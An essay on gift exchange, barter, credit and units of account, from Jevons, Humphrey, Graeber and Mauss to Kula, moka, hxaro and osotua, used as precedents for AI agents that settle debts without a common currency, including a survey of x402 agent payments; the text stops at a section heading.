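# Gift and credit exchange as precedents for AI agents that settle obligations without a common currency

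## Barter, gifts, credit and money

In gift exchange and credit, one side delivers now and the other makes its return later. People in many societies have traded food, labour and goods this way, with little or no money. Each delivery creates an obligation, which is what the recipient is expected to give or do in return. Payment, return service, cancellation or forgiveness settles the obligation. The same arrangements might serve AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that buy things, do work or take other actions for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal.

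Suppose a publisher's agent translates a document for a software firm's agent, which is good at finding faults in code. The publisher's agent doesn't want any code checked today, but it may next month. (Here and below, an agent "wants" something when its principal's task calls for it.) The two agents can still complete the exchange, and there are four ways they could try.

### Four ways to close an exchange

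Barter is the direct exchange of goods or services on the spot, without money or debt. If one agent traded a translation for another's code check, neither would owe anything or need to remember anything afterward. Barter fails if only one of them has something the other can use. Economists, following Jevons, call the missing condition a double coincidence of wants. His *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875) gives the example of a hunter who has plenty of game but no ammunition, when the people who have ammunition may already have enough game.

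The publisher's agent could hand over the translation anyway, without naming a price or a date. This is gift exchange, which differs from charity because both sides still expect a return. The software firm's agent now owes something, but neither side has said what. Both agents have to remember the gift so that the receiver can reciprocate and the giver can notice if it doesn't. If the receiver forgets, the giver has no document to prove that anything is owed.

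With credit, the receiver takes the translation in return for a definite debt, recorded or agreed, such as "one check of up to 500 lines of code, by the end of March". Memory matters less because the creditor can keep a signed record and present it when the debt is due. If the record is an IOU, a transferable promise that names the debtor, the publisher's agent doesn't have to wait until it has code of its own to check. It can give the IOU to a third agent that needs code checked now, and the software firm's agent then owes the check to that third agent.

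The last way is money, meaning a common currency that every party accepts in exchange for anything. The software firm's agent pays 40 cents and owes nothing more, so neither agent has to remember the other or meet it again. A bank or a public ledger must still record who holds which balance, but the traders don't have to. Paying with money can also involve credit. A card payment looks final to the buyer, but the seller is a creditor until it settles, which commonly takes one to three business days according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of agents that trade over blockchains.

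### A currency and a unit of account

The 40 cents in the example was both the payment and the measure of how much the translation was worth. Measuring worth is the function of a unit of account, the measure in which people record debts, and a unit of account need not circulate.

Chile has had a unit of account separate from its currency since 1967, when the government introduced the Unidad de Fomento, or UF. The government ties the UF's value in pesos to a price index. According to the economics blog Moneyness (2013), Chileans quote rents, mortgages, car loans and alimony in UF, and wages and shop prices in pesos. The UF has no coins or notes, so a tenant who owes 20 UF of rent looks up the day's rate and pays in pesos. *Indexed Units of Account* records that Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay copied the idea.

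Chile's unit of account still depends on a currency, but villagers in ancient Egypt's Deir el-Medina bartered using a unit of account without any currency. They priced goods in weights of metal, but no metal changed hands. According to *Prices of Commodities*, an encyclopedia article on the village's records, two traders each put together a heap of objects until both heaps were worth the same number of weights, and then they swapped heaps.

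Two agents without a common currency could still set prices and record debts in a shared unit, such as dollars, minutes of computing time or standard pages of translation. They wouldn't need to hold any of these, and could settle their debts in whatever work each can do.

### Eight agents and eight goods

In an essay on whether markets of AI agents will need money, Imas and Krishnan gave language models a barter puzzle similar to this one. Eight agents each own one good, and each wants one good that belongs to another agent, with no two wanting the same good.

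There are 14,833 ways to assign the wants. Pick any two agents and suppose that each wants what the other has. The remaining six can then have their wants arranged among themselves in 265 ways, so this pair matches in 265 cases out of 14,833, or about 1.8 per cent. Eight agents form 28 pairs, which gives

28 × 265 / 14,833 ≈ 0.50

matching pairs on average. Half a pair is one agent, so about one agent in eight can barter directly. In 61 per cent of the possible assignments nobody can.

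A larger market doesn't help. With a hundred agents, the expected number of matching pairs is still about one half, so only one agent in a hundred can barter. Better search doesn't help either, because the calculation already assumes that every agent knows what all the others own and want. Jevons thought that the printing press could to some degree bring about the double coincidence, and described a newspaper, *The Exchange and Mart*, in which one reader offered old coins and a bicycle for a good concertina. But a newspaper could only help people find matches that already existed, and AI agents would have the same limit even if they searched far faster.

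Yet all eight agents can get what they want without money. Because each good has exactly one taker, a path from any agent to the owner of the good it wants, then to the owner of the good that agent wants, and so on, must return to where it began. Every agent therefore lies on one closed cycle of wants. On average, seven of the eight lie on a cycle of three or more, and in about a third of the assignments a single cycle includes all eight. If every member of a cycle hands its good to the agent that wants it, all of them are satisfied. However, somebody has to see the whole cycle, and one member that fails to deliver leaves another with nothing. The assumption that each good has exactly one taker is also a simplification. If several agents may want the same good, the expected number of matching pairs rises slightly, to 0.57, but some agents may then lie on no cycle at all.

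Agents can also work through a cycle in pairs. The first agent swaps its good for the second's, which it wants. The second has no use for the good it receives, but swaps it with the third agent for the one it wants. Seven such swaps satisfy all eight agents. By then the first agent's good has passed along the whole cycle, and most of the agents that took it did so only to pass it on. Jevons distinguished purchase from barter in this way, defining money as an object that people hold briefly until they part with it in a second exchange. Services can't be passed on like this. Once the publisher's agent has translated a contract for a software firm, the translation is of no use to anyone else, so only a promise of future translation could circulate.

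Jevons listed two further difficulties with barter. First, without a common measure, traders need an exchange ratio for every pair of goods, which makes 28 ratios for eight goods and 4,950 for a hundred. A unit of account solves this without any currency. Second, some goods can't be divided, so a tailor can't trade part of a coat for bread. Credit solves this, since the baker can let the tailor run up a debt until it equals the value of a coat. Jevons also took barter to be the earliest form of exchange, but that is a separate and disputed claim.

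*Money as Minimal Complexity* (Dubey, Sahi and Shubik, 2015) compares systems of exchange by the time it may take to turn one good into another and the information a trader needs to work out the exchange ratio. It proves that with more than three goods, and under certain conditions of fairness and convenience, exactly three designs cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. In the first, every good trades against every other. In the second, the markets form a ring, with each good trading for the next. The third is a star with money at the centre, where any good is at most two trades away from any other. The theorem covers only spot markets, not debts.

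### The helping game

Gifts and credit are riskier than barter for the side that delivers first, which has borne a cost and holds nothing in return. Game theorists model this as the helping game, or donation game, in which one player can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Say the translation costs the publisher's agent 2 cents in computing and is worth 10 cents to the software firm's agent. If the two meet only once, the publisher's agent loses 2 cents by helping, so it will refuse if it considers only its own payoff. Its refusal leaves the two agents together 8 cents worse off than if it had helped.

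Now let the game repeat, with the players taking turns to help. The continuation factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts, or how likely it is to happen. Suppose also that one refusal ends all help for good. For the player whose turn it is, carrying on is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²)

and refusing is worth nothing. Helping pays when δ is greater than c/b. With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 10, a 20 per cent chance of another round is the break-even point. If the translation cost 8 cents, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. Small favours that matter a lot to the receiver can survive between near-strangers, and expensive ones need a lasting relationship.

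Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. Each party needs to remember only its own dealings, but the same two parties must meet again. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others. It works without repeat meetings but has a more demanding requirement, which is that news of what each party did must reach strangers. In the simplest model, each player gives help once and needs help once, with different partners, and a giver knows the other player's record with probability q. A player that always helps gets b − c. One that never helps still gets b from givers who don't know its record, or (1 − q)b on average. Helping does better when q is greater than c/b, the same threshold as before, with the chance of knowing the record replacing the chance of meeting again.

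A group that relies on indirect reciprocity also has to agree on what counts as good conduct. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides such a norm into an action rule, for how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, for how each action changes the actor's reputation. The assessment rule is harder to write because it has to cover, for example, whether refusing to help a known cheat counts against the refuser.

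### How AI agents pay today

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe agents that would often have reason to compensate one another. In one example, an agent asks a robot near the site of a task to do it, and pays the robot for its time and energy. They assume agents will be paid in something like a currency, and suggest that a special currency for agents might partly shield the human economy from trouble in the agent economy.

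The payment systems that companies have built for AI agents so far run mostly on money that people already use. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes two kinds of payment. In the first, an agent books a flight or reorders stock for a person, and the payment is of ordinary size and goes over the card networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 Mastercard's system for agents was live for US cardholders and Visa's was in trials. In the second kind, one program buys a single answer from another, often for well under a dollar, and usually pays in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer keeps at a fixed value, normally one US dollar.

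The most widely used protocol for these small payments is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes the steps. An agent requests something from a server, which replies with the web's old status code 402, "Payment Required", a price and an address. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. The server checks the payment, then sends the goods and a receipt. A go-between called a facilitator usually records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger kept jointly by many computers, and pays the network's fee. According to Hodge's count in *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), 99.6 per cent of the value moved through x402 was in one stablecoin, USDC.

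Payment counts are a poor guide to how much AI agents trade. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, and over 87 per cent were for less than ten cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, and found that about 85 per cent of them moved within a single wallet or a linked cluster of wallets. They could show that only $187,861 reached a service they could name, though the true figure for independent trade may be much higher. After screening out self-payments and other suspect flows, Hodge judged that between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining value looked like the work of agents. Trade between agents is still small, and its conventions are not yet settled.

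One reason to want another way to settle is that transaction fees can exceed very small debts. Card companies charge around 3 per cent plus 30 cents (O'Grady and Policharla, *Bajillion*, 2026), so a ten-cent purchase would carry a fee three times its price. Blockchain fees are much lower. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. That is a small fraction of ten cents, but more than double a payment of a tenth of a cent, the size O'Grady and Policharla have in mind. When debts are smaller than about a quarter of a cent, it therefore makes sense to let them add up before anyone pays.

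Two agents may also have no payment system in common, for example when one holds only stablecoins and the other takes only cards. This reason is probably getting weaker. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer standard from the payment company Stripe and its partner Tempo, supports both cards and stablecoins, and its users can already buy from x402 sellers.

Agents without accounts or funds are the more durable case. Buying a service online has usually required an account, a registered means of payment and an access key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) observes that an agent that needs one answer can't wait to set these up, and that giving it an unrestricted company card isn't acceptable either. Under x402 the agent needs no account with the seller, but someone must still fund its wallet. An agent with useful skills but an empty wallet, like the code checker in the example, can offer only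 its future work.

An offer of future work has value only if the agent, or a principal who will answer for it, is still there when the work is due. O'Grady and Policharla design their payment system for a short-lived program that pays for what it needs, finishes its task and disappears.

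## What is known about exchange before money

Jevons believed that people bartered before they had money, and economics textbooks commonly add that credit came after money. Many anthropologists reject this history, among them Bill Maurer, who calls it fictional in UC Irvine's *Was barter the first form of currency?* (2025). The order matters for AI agents because credit may depend on an existing currency if it came last. If people relied on favours and debts before they had money, agents without a common currency have precedents older than money.

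### Smith and Menger on the origin of money

Adam Smith gave the best-known account of how money arose from barter in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Origin and Use of Money*. He argued that once people specialise, they must get most of what they need from others. But a butcher with spare meat can't sell it to the brewer and the baker if he already has all the beer and bread he wants. Any prudent person would therefore keep a stock of something that few people would refuse. Smith listed goods that had served this purpose, including salt in Abyssinia, dried cod in Newfoundland and tobacco in Virginia. He had also heard of a Scottish village where workmen paid for their drink at the alehouse with nails. People eventually settled on metals because they keep well and can be divided and melted together again. Weighing and testing metal at every sale was a nuisance, so governments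 began to stamp it, which led to coins.

In Smith's example, the butcher and the baker fail to trade. Smith didn't consider that the butcher might hand over the meat and let the baker owe him for it.

In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Carl Menger tried to explain how a market could settle on one good as money without anybody deciding it. He starts from the fact that some goods are more saleable than others, meaning that their owners can sell them at any time with little loss. Corn is very saleable, while astronomical instruments and Sanskrit writings are not. If someone brings an instrument to market and nobody who wants it has what he needs, he does better to swap it for corn, even if he has no use for corn, because he can then get what he needs more easily. A few traders notice this first. Others see them do well and copy them, and each new person who accepts corn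 makes it easier to pass on.

Menger pointed out that no reliable record describes a people adopting money by law or agreement, which is how Plato and Aristotle thought money began. But he mainly deduced his own account from how self-interested traders would behave, so it too needed evidence that people had once traded that way.

### Barter in a Nepalese valley

Critics of Smith often quote a sentence from *Barter and Economic Disintegration* (Humphrey, 1985): "No example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described". Humphrey added that nobody had described money emerging from such an economy either. On the next page she made a weaker claim, that economies dominated by barter were very rare. Her note cites Thomas Crump, whose survey of the literature had found three.

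Most of Humphrey's article is about the Lhomi, farmers and traders in north-east Nepal whom she visited in 1979. They lived in about a dozen villages on steep slopes near the Tibetan border. Rice grew near the river, potatoes and barley grew much higher up, and yaks grazed above the tree line, so people at different heights had different things to exchange. The Lhomi swapped potatoes for grain from lower villages, and farm produce for butter, dried meat and woollen goods from Tibetan herders. Their most profitable trade had been carrying grain north, exchanging it for Tibetan salt, and taking the salt south to exchange for more grain.

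The salt trade collapsed during the twentieth century. Indian salt reached the southern hills from the 1920s, and China later cut off the Tibetan supply. Humphrey reports exchange rates that Hanna Rauber collected among similar traders in north-west Nepal. In about 1900 a trader could exchange one measure of rice for ten of salt at a Tibetan market, then exchange each measure of salt for five or six of rice in a district to the south. A trader who started with one measure of rice therefore ended with 50 or 60, before the costs of the journey. By 1977 the same round trip yielded only three or four. The Lhomi told Humphrey that the same thing had happened to them.

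The headmen of the people Humphrey studied had collected taxes in rupees in the nineteenth century, and the region's wool trade had long used money, so these people were not living as people had before money. Humphrey concluded that they bartered because they had become poor, little money reached them, and they wanted to stay independent of their neighbours. In her view, most modern barter exists alongside money, among people who have partly withdrawn from money markets.

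Her observations also weaken some of the usual objections to barter. The Lhomi didn't have to search for a double coincidence of wants, because everyone knew who grew what and when people came to trade. They also didn't need a rate for every pair of goods, because they never traded many of the pairs. For example, nobody would swap a cow for as much grain as a person could carry. In the village of Pang Dok, the rates for common foods were roughly consistent. One measure of salt was worth two of maize, and two of maize were worth three of seed potatoes. These rates imply that one measure of salt was worth three of seed potatoes, and people did exchange it for three or four.

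But the Lhomi had no unit of account. They usually measured goods by the pot, and pots varied in size. Money was one more good to barter, and prices in rupees didn't match the barter rates between other goods. In Pang Dok, a pot of potatoes cost 2 rupees and a pot of rice was worth one and a half pots of potatoes, so rice should have cost 3 rupees, but it cost 8. The Lhomi didn't exploit price differences between villages. Software that compared the rates of many trading partners would probably find such gaps quickly.

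Trade in valuables often involved delay, so one side had to trust the other. The Lhomi relied on distant kin, ritual friends, and trading friends among the Tibetan herders. Sons inherited these trading friendships from their fathers, and an active trader might have five or six. Trusted partners could still fail to settle their debts. A man named Lhagpa gave three yaks to a distant relative for a deal that failed, and five years later he was still owed for them. Where trust was missing, people travelled far to swap on the spot. Farmers from the neighbouring Gurung people walked for days up to the Lhomi villages to exchange grain for seed potatoes, because they doubted that the Lhomi would bring the potatoes down before planting time.

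Humphrey judged that this kind of credit is inherently limited because traders can extend it only to people they know. AI agents that relied on trusted partners would have the same limit.

### Credit among neighbours

The anthropologist David Graeber argued that credit came before both money and barter. In *On the invention of money* (2011), a defence of his book *Debt*, he argues that Adam Smith wrongly assumed people trade only on the spot. Neighbours can give now and collect a favour later, so they don't each need to have what the other wants at that moment, and they have no reason to invent money.

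According to Graeber, anthropologists who studied societies without money found mostly loose obligations. If someone praises a neighbour's pig, the owner hands it over and insists he wants nothing back, but both know the receiver now owes him a favour. Nobody gives the favour an exact value. People rank goods roughly, with canoes above pigs and pigs above chickens, but have no exchange rate between pigs and canoes.

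Graeber therefore looked for the origin of money in law rather than in favours between neighbours, because people demand exact compensation for a lost eye even if they would shrug off a poor gift. Medieval Welsh law set a value on almost everything in a house, down to the floorboards, though apparently no markets sold such things at the time.

Graeber accepted that barter is common but held that it happens mostly between strangers. Some barter is occasional, as among the Nambikwara of the Amazon. When two bands met to trade, the hosts first hid their women and children, and then the bands made speeches and danced. A man who wanted to keep his axe called it old and dull. Each trader finally snatched the object from the other's hand, and snatching too soon could start a fight. Other groups traded regularly, knew what the other side would bring, and kept to customary rates. The Gunwinngu of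 northern Australia, for example, took part in ceremonies where one group exchanged cloth for another's spears amid dancing, sex and mock attacks. Graeber's last case is barter among people who are used to money and suddenly lose access to it, such as prisoners of war or Russians in the 1990s.

Graeber overstated the evidence in at least two places. He claimed that, out of thousands of societies studied, none without money ran on barter, but Humphrey mentions three possible cases in a note. His rule that barter is for strangers also fits the Lhomi badly, since they usually bartered with people they knew. Hummel, reviewing Graeber's book for Econlib (2012), similarly objects that Humphrey's article is more cautious than Graeber suggests and discusses barter with delayed payment.

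### How common barter is

Earlier anthropologists had reported barter in many places, and Chapman's *Barter as a Universal Mode of Exchange* (1980) opens with quotations from four of them. Malinowski found that the Trobriand Islanders in the Pacific had their own word for barter, *gimwali*, and clearly distinguished it from other kinds of exchange. Thurnwald wrote that even hunter-gatherers such as the Veddas and the Pygmies of Central Africa bartered regularly. McCarthy thought barter went on all over Australia. Herskovits called it by far the most common mode of exchange in the literature on trade in societies without writing.

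These reports are compatible with Humphrey's weaker claim, because a people can barter regularly with outsiders while mostly sharing food and helping one another at home. Chapman's article also supports part of the case against Smith. Graeber cites it for the argument that barter concerned only with the things exchanged, and not with the people exchanging them, may never have existed.

Humphrey herself later gave barter more importance. In *Barter, Exchange and Value*, Humphrey and Hugh-Jones (1992) object both to economists who treat barter as an inefficient substitute for a market and to anthropologists who dismiss it as haggling. They propose that barter may have its own social and moral rules. In their introduction, they describe an art dealer who wanted a carving in the Celebes (now Sulawesi, Indonesia). The owner refused any sum of money and demanded two oxen, so the dealer had someone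 buy a pair at a nearby market and traded them for the carving. The owner preferred barter even though money was available, so poverty or a shortage of cash can't explain every case.

The economist George Selgin defends Smith in *Is Barter a Myth?* (2016). He argues that if barter works as badly as Smith thought, any society that depended on it would soon have adopted money or collapsed, so we should not expect anthropologists to find one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the lack of examples refutes Smith, but it also means that the lack of examples can't count as evidence for him.

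Selgin argues more convincingly that Smith's account doesn't need barter inside villages. Families and close communities can manage with favours because their members deal with one another repeatedly and so trust one another. Specialisation brings larger gains when people trade beyond the village, where that trust is missing, and Graeber agrees that strangers barter. Money could therefore have started in trade between communities. Selgin also shows that Graeber was wrong about Menger, who wrote in an 1892 encyclopedia article that gifts, fines, compensation for killings and transfers within families had existed long before people exchanged goods to any important extent.

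A debt can be exact without money, which matters for agents that can't pay in money. Someone who borrows a hamburger and promises two on Tuesday owes exactly two hamburgers. Selgin corrects Graeber on this point, since Graeber held that only money turns a vague obligation into an exact debt.

Ganev (2025), in *Has the barter theory of the origins of money been rejected?*, separates two theories that the debate often mixes up. The first is that purely self-interested people once ran whole market economies on barter until they found something more efficient. Ganev accepts that the evidence refutes this theory, but argues that nobody has refuted the older one, which requires only that some people sometimes swapped goods and that money grew out of those swaps.

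Ganev also questions how much Humphrey's article can prove, because it examines one people in detail and starts from the assumption that barter didn't come before money. A general test would have to cover well over a thousand described societies and define in advance what counts as an absence of barter. Ganev names the three regions that Crump listed as possible exceptions (pre-colonial Mexico, the Congo basin and the north coast of New Guinea), but Crump said only that these "might" have provided a setting in which money could emerge. The theory Ganev defends is also so modest that it is hard to think of evidence that could refute it, and he doesn't claim that anyone has shown it to be true.

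Graeber and Selgin agree on more than their tone suggests, since both expect people who know each other to rely on favours and debts, and strangers to barter or pay. Humphrey adopts the economist Charles Goodhart's argument that sellers need payment in money when they know too little about a buyer to trust a promise. Goodhart thought credit cards reduce the use of money by supplying some of that information. AI agents will often meet as strangers, so whether they can use credit depends on how much one agent can find out about another before delivering.

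### Beads and bronze rings

Anthropologists have observed exchange only among recent peoples. By the time Humphrey wrote, money had existed for more than two thousand years and had reached nearly every economy. Observations of the Lhomi and the Nambikwara are evidence of what people can do with little or no money, but they don't establish what people did 30,000 years ago.

Archaeologists have objects from before money, but they don't have an account of why those objects moved. An object found far from its source may have been a purchase, a gift, tribute, compensation for a killing, or the property of someone who migrated. Ganev points out that archaeologists have no agreed test to distinguish barter from these other possibilities.

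The best evidence that objects travelled far comes from ostrich eggshell beads. A team led by Brian Stewart of the University of Michigan studied 27 of them from two rock shelters in the highlands of Lesotho, in southern Africa. The ratio of strontium isotopes in soil varies from place to place, and plants, animals and eggshells take on the local ratio, so the team could compare each bead with samples from around the region. Archaeology's *Prehistoric Eggshell Beads Hint at Exchange Networks* (2020) reported that about 80 per cent of the beads were made from shells from outside the highlands. Stewart put their source at least 200 miles away. The beads were about 30,000 years old.

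*Ostrich eggshell bead strontium isotopes reveal persistent macroscale social networking* (2020) places the beads among exchange networks in which hunter-gatherers give symbolic gifts to build ties with other groups that can help in hard times. The usual model for such networks is *hxaro*, a system of gifts and delayed returns in the Kalahari Desert, but the paper says nobody knows how old hxaro is. The chemistry can show where a shell came from, but not whether anyone owed something for it. According to Science News' *An ancient social safety net in Africa was built on beads*, the researchers can't say whether people exchanged the ancient beads in the same way as hxaro gifts.

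*Ostrich eggshell beads reveal 50,000-year-old social network in Africa* (Miller and Wang, 2021) covers a longer period and a larger area, but its evidence of exchange is weaker. Miller and Wang compared the sizes of 1,516 beads from 31 sites in eastern and southern Africa. Eastern beads stayed about the same size for 50,000 years, averaging 6.9 millimetres across. Southern beads averaged 6.7 millimetres between about 50,000 and 33,000 years ago and then almost disappeared. When they became common again, about 19,000 years ago, they were only around 4.5 millimetres across. Miller and Wang infer that a network of contacts spanning some 3,000 kilometres connected the two regions until about 33,000 years ago.

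Only 14 of the southern beads date from the period of supposed contact, and 12 of those came from a single cave. Miller and Wang found no statistically significant difference between the early beads of the two regions, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one. None of the three early southern sites shows signs of bead-making, so the beads may have arrived ready-made. But people can also copy a style without trading, so matching sizes are evidence of contact but only weak evidence of exchange.

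Bronze Age metal comes closer to a possible means of payment. In *The origins of money*, Kuijpers and Popa (2021) examined the weights of 5,028 rings, rib-shaped pieces and axe blades from Central Europe to see whether a person could have told them apart by hand, since people don't feel small differences in weight. They calculated that 70.3 per cent of the rings would have felt the same as a ring of 195.5 grams. Some of the ribs and axe blades also matched the rings, and the different objects were found together.

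Kuijpers and Popa conclude that the rings were suitable as commodity money, meaning a useful good that people also accept as payment. They think copying the rings may have led people in the region to develop a system of weighing. The weights are good evidence that one ring could stand in for another. But equal pieces would also have been convenient for people who paid tribute or fines, or who stored metal for casting, so the rings alone can't show that buyers and sellers used them in a market.

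### Silver and barley in Mesopotamia

Written records can show what people owed, even when nothing changed hands. According to Graeber, the earliest records of money are administrative documents from Mesopotamia. Temples and palaces there kept accounts for thousands of people who farmed, herded, fished and worked in workshops. Officials had to feed these people and track what each part of the organisation produced and used.

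To do this, they needed to compare unlike goods. Graeber follows the economist Michael Hudson, who traced the silver shekel to the temples' barley rations. Officials set one shekel equal in value to the barley that gave a temple worker two meals a day for a month. They could then record all sorts of goods as amounts of silver without handing over any silver. The shekel was a unit of account, like the weights of metal that villagers at Deir el-Medina used for pricing.

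Graeber also argues that people in Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, bought everyday goods on credit. His main evidence is that they never made scales accurate enough to weigh the tiny amount of silver that would pay for a cask of beer or a hammer, although they had the skill. This is good evidence that they didn't pay for such things in silver, but weaker evidence for credit, since buyers could have paid on the spot in barley or other goods.

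Barter may still have played a part in how silver became the unit of account. Robert Murphy, the economist whom Graeber was answering, argued that merchants must have used silver in spot trades with distant partners before the temples adopted it. Graeber called this argument circular because it assumed that money can arise only from barter, but he granted that long-distance traders may have used silver to fix rates between goods. The temple accounts can't settle the question because they come from organisations that were already large and no longer used simpler forms of exchange.

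These accounts are also an imperfect model for independent AI agents. A temple had the authority to set the rate between silver and barley, and it held the stores that fed its workers. Two agents working for different principals would have to agree on a rate themselves, and neither would control what the other needs.

### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported claim is that people can exchange goods and help for long periods with little or no money changing hands. Both sides in the dispute accept this, and anthropologists have observed it. Good evidence also shows that barter has been widespread among recent peoples but has rarely been their main way of getting what they need. The textbook claim that societies without money generally lived by barter is very probably false.

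There is also good evidence that early Mesopotamian institutions kept accounts in silver without paying in it, although the link between the shekel and a month's barley is Hudson's reconstruction. Other claims rest on more inference. The Lesotho beads travelled a long way, but the claim that they were gifts between friends is a reasonable guess. So are the claims that Bronze Age rings were money and that people in Sumer used credit in everyday life.

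Scholars still disagree about whether money grew out of barter. It may have grown out of barter between strangers, as Selgin and Ganev allow, or out of temple accounts or legal fines, and its origin may differ from place to place. Favours and loose obligations are probably older than money, since Menger and Graeber both thought so despite disagreeing about what came next. But favours leave nothing for archaeologists to find, so neither could show this directly.

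## How a gift creates a debt

A gift has no price or contract, yet in many societies the receiver has little choice but to give something back. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss tried to explain why in a 1925 essay, which Jane Guyer has translated as *The Gift* (Mauss, 2020). He compared reports from Polynesia, Melanesia and the north-west coast of America with several old legal codes. Throughout, he found that people described their gifts as voluntary but treated them as compulsory.

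### Giving, accepting and returning

Mauss distinguished three duties, which New World Encyclopedia's *Marcel Mauss* explains. People must give, because a gift starts a relationship or keeps one going. They must accept, because refusing a gift means rejecting the relationship. They must give something in return, or they lose honour and status. In Polynesia they could also lose mana, the spiritual source of a person's authority and wealth.

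In these reports, the gifts passed mostly between clans, tribes and families, which dealt with each other through their chiefs. They exchanged feasts, rites, marriages and military help as well as goods. Mauss wrote that even when the occasion was polite, a group risked private or public war if it failed in its duties. Like a chief, an AI agent makes the exchange for someone else, its principal, who benefits and may be held responsible for the return.

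Mauss also wanted to know what compels the receiver to give something back, and he took his answer from New Zealand. *Ko te hau tēnā o tō taonga…* traces the correspondence in the 1890s between the Maori scholar Tāmati Ranapiri and the ethnographer Elsdon Best. In a case Ranapiri described, one person gives a valuable to a second, who gives it to a third. When the third later gives the second something in return, the second must pass it to the first, because this return gift is the *hau* of the original. Mauss translated *hau* as the spirit of the gift, and believed that it contained something of the giver and always sought to return to its origin.

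The anthropologist Raymond Firth objected that neither Ranapiri's text nor other knowledge of the Maori supported this. As *The economic anthropologist as romantic bricoleur* puts the criticism, it was Mauss who attached the hau to persons. Ranapiri's example also involves three people, though two would be enough to show that a gift must return to its giver, as Mauss claimed. The third person makes sense if hau instead means the yield on a gift. On this reading, the second person gained something by passing the first person's valuable to the third, and that gain belongs to the first.

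Firth's criticism weakens Mauss's explanation of the three duties but not his evidence for them, most of which came from other peoples. Fear of losing honour, partners or peace may be enough to make people return gifts. This kind of explanation could apply to software, unlike one based on a spirit in the gift.

### Why the return is late and unequal

Suppose the publisher's agent gives the software firm's agent a translation, and an hour later the software firm's agent repays it with a code check of exactly the same value. Neither then owes the other anything or has a reason to deal with it again. The result is the same as if they had bartered. Between people, a prompt and exact return can also be an insult, because it suggests that the receiver doesn't want to owe the giver anything.

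A delay in returning a gift keeps one side in debt, which gives the other side a reason to stay in touch. But an exact return, however late, would still settle the debt and remove that reason. If the return is larger or smaller than the gift, or of a different kind, the two sides can't say they are even, and another gift is due. In terms of the helping game, an open balance can raise the continuation factor, the chance that the two will meet again.

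But the debtor may prefer to stay away, so gift exchange needs some penalty for people who never give anything back. Three well-known systems combine delay, inequality and penalties in different ways.

### Kula, moka and hxaro

Bronisław Malinowski made the Kula ring famous in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922). Its members live in 18 island communities off the eastern end of New Guinea, and some sail hundreds of miles to exchange shell ornaments that have no practical use. Red necklaces travel clockwise around the ring and white armbands travel the other way. Whoever receives one kind must give the other in return. The receiver may keep a piece only for a limited time before passing it on to another partner. Partners also owe each other hospitality and protection, ideally for life. No court enforces these obligations, but a man who is slow to pass things on soon gets a bad reputation.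 On the same voyages, people trade ordinary goods through a separate system of barter called *gimwali*.

In moka, an exchange of pigs and formerly also pearl shells around Mount Hagen in Papua New Guinea, the return should exceed the gift. A man who gives back only what he received has repaid a debt but earned no credit. If he gives more, the extra, which is what the word moka refers to, brings him prestige and puts the first giver in his debt. Successful givers become "big men", who have influence but can't command anyone. Those who don't repay in full are "rubbish men", and people avoid giving to them.

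The rule makes gifts grow quickly. If every return were a quarter larger than the gift before it, ten pigs would become 93 after ten returns. Eventually a big man fails to make his return, because the land can't feed enough pigs or his followers can't raise them. This also hurts the winner, who was counting on that return to repay his own supporters. A film from the 1970s follows a big man called Ongka, who needed three attempts to stage a gift of 600 pigs, eight cows, twelve cassowaries, a truck and 10,000 Australian dollars.

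*Hxaro*, the Kalahari system that archaeologists use as a model for ancient bead exchange, is less competitive. Polly Wiessner studied it among Ju/'hoansi hunter-gatherers in Botswana and Namibia. Partners give each other things such as beads, arrows and clothing. The return gift comes months or years later and need not match the first exactly in value. The objects matter less than the claim that comes with them, which lets a family in a bad season go to a partner who lives elsewhere and share the food and water there. Gifts in good years show that the partnership still holds, so hxaro works as insurance against local shortages.

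### Giving according to need

The Maasai, herders in Kenya and Tanzania, have a form of giving that creates no debt. They call it *osotua*, their word for the umbilical cord. Partners ask each other for livestock or other help only when they are in need, and only for as much as they need. The partner who is asked must give unless doing so would endanger his own survival.

It is improper to speak of payment between osotua partners. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues, 2019) reports that if one partner is always needier, help may flow in one direction for as long as the partnership lasts. The obligation to help comes from the partnership and not from any particular gift, so giving something back cannot settle it. Partnerships often grow out of childhood friendships and years of small gifts, which makes them slow to replace.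 The partners' children are supposed to continue the partnership.

The same people also lend livestock on stricter terms, called *esile* (debt). The borrower must repay with an animal worth at least as much, and his heirs inherit what he still owes. A creditor may forgive the debt but from then on call the borrower *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which is a mild public rebuke. Herders use esile when they want a particular kind of animal, such as one of the right colour for a ceremony. The Samburu, neighbours who speak the same language, don't make such loans to brothers, in-laws or osotua partners, because they couldn't argue with them over repayment.

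American ranchers make a similar distinction. Cronk and colleagues report that neighbours in Arizona and New Mexico help one another brand and ship cattle, and expect the same amount of help in return. If a rancher is injured, the neighbours help without keeping track of what is owed. Ranchers can plan an exchange of labour around branding because it happens every year, but they can't predict who will be injured.

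### The herd simulations

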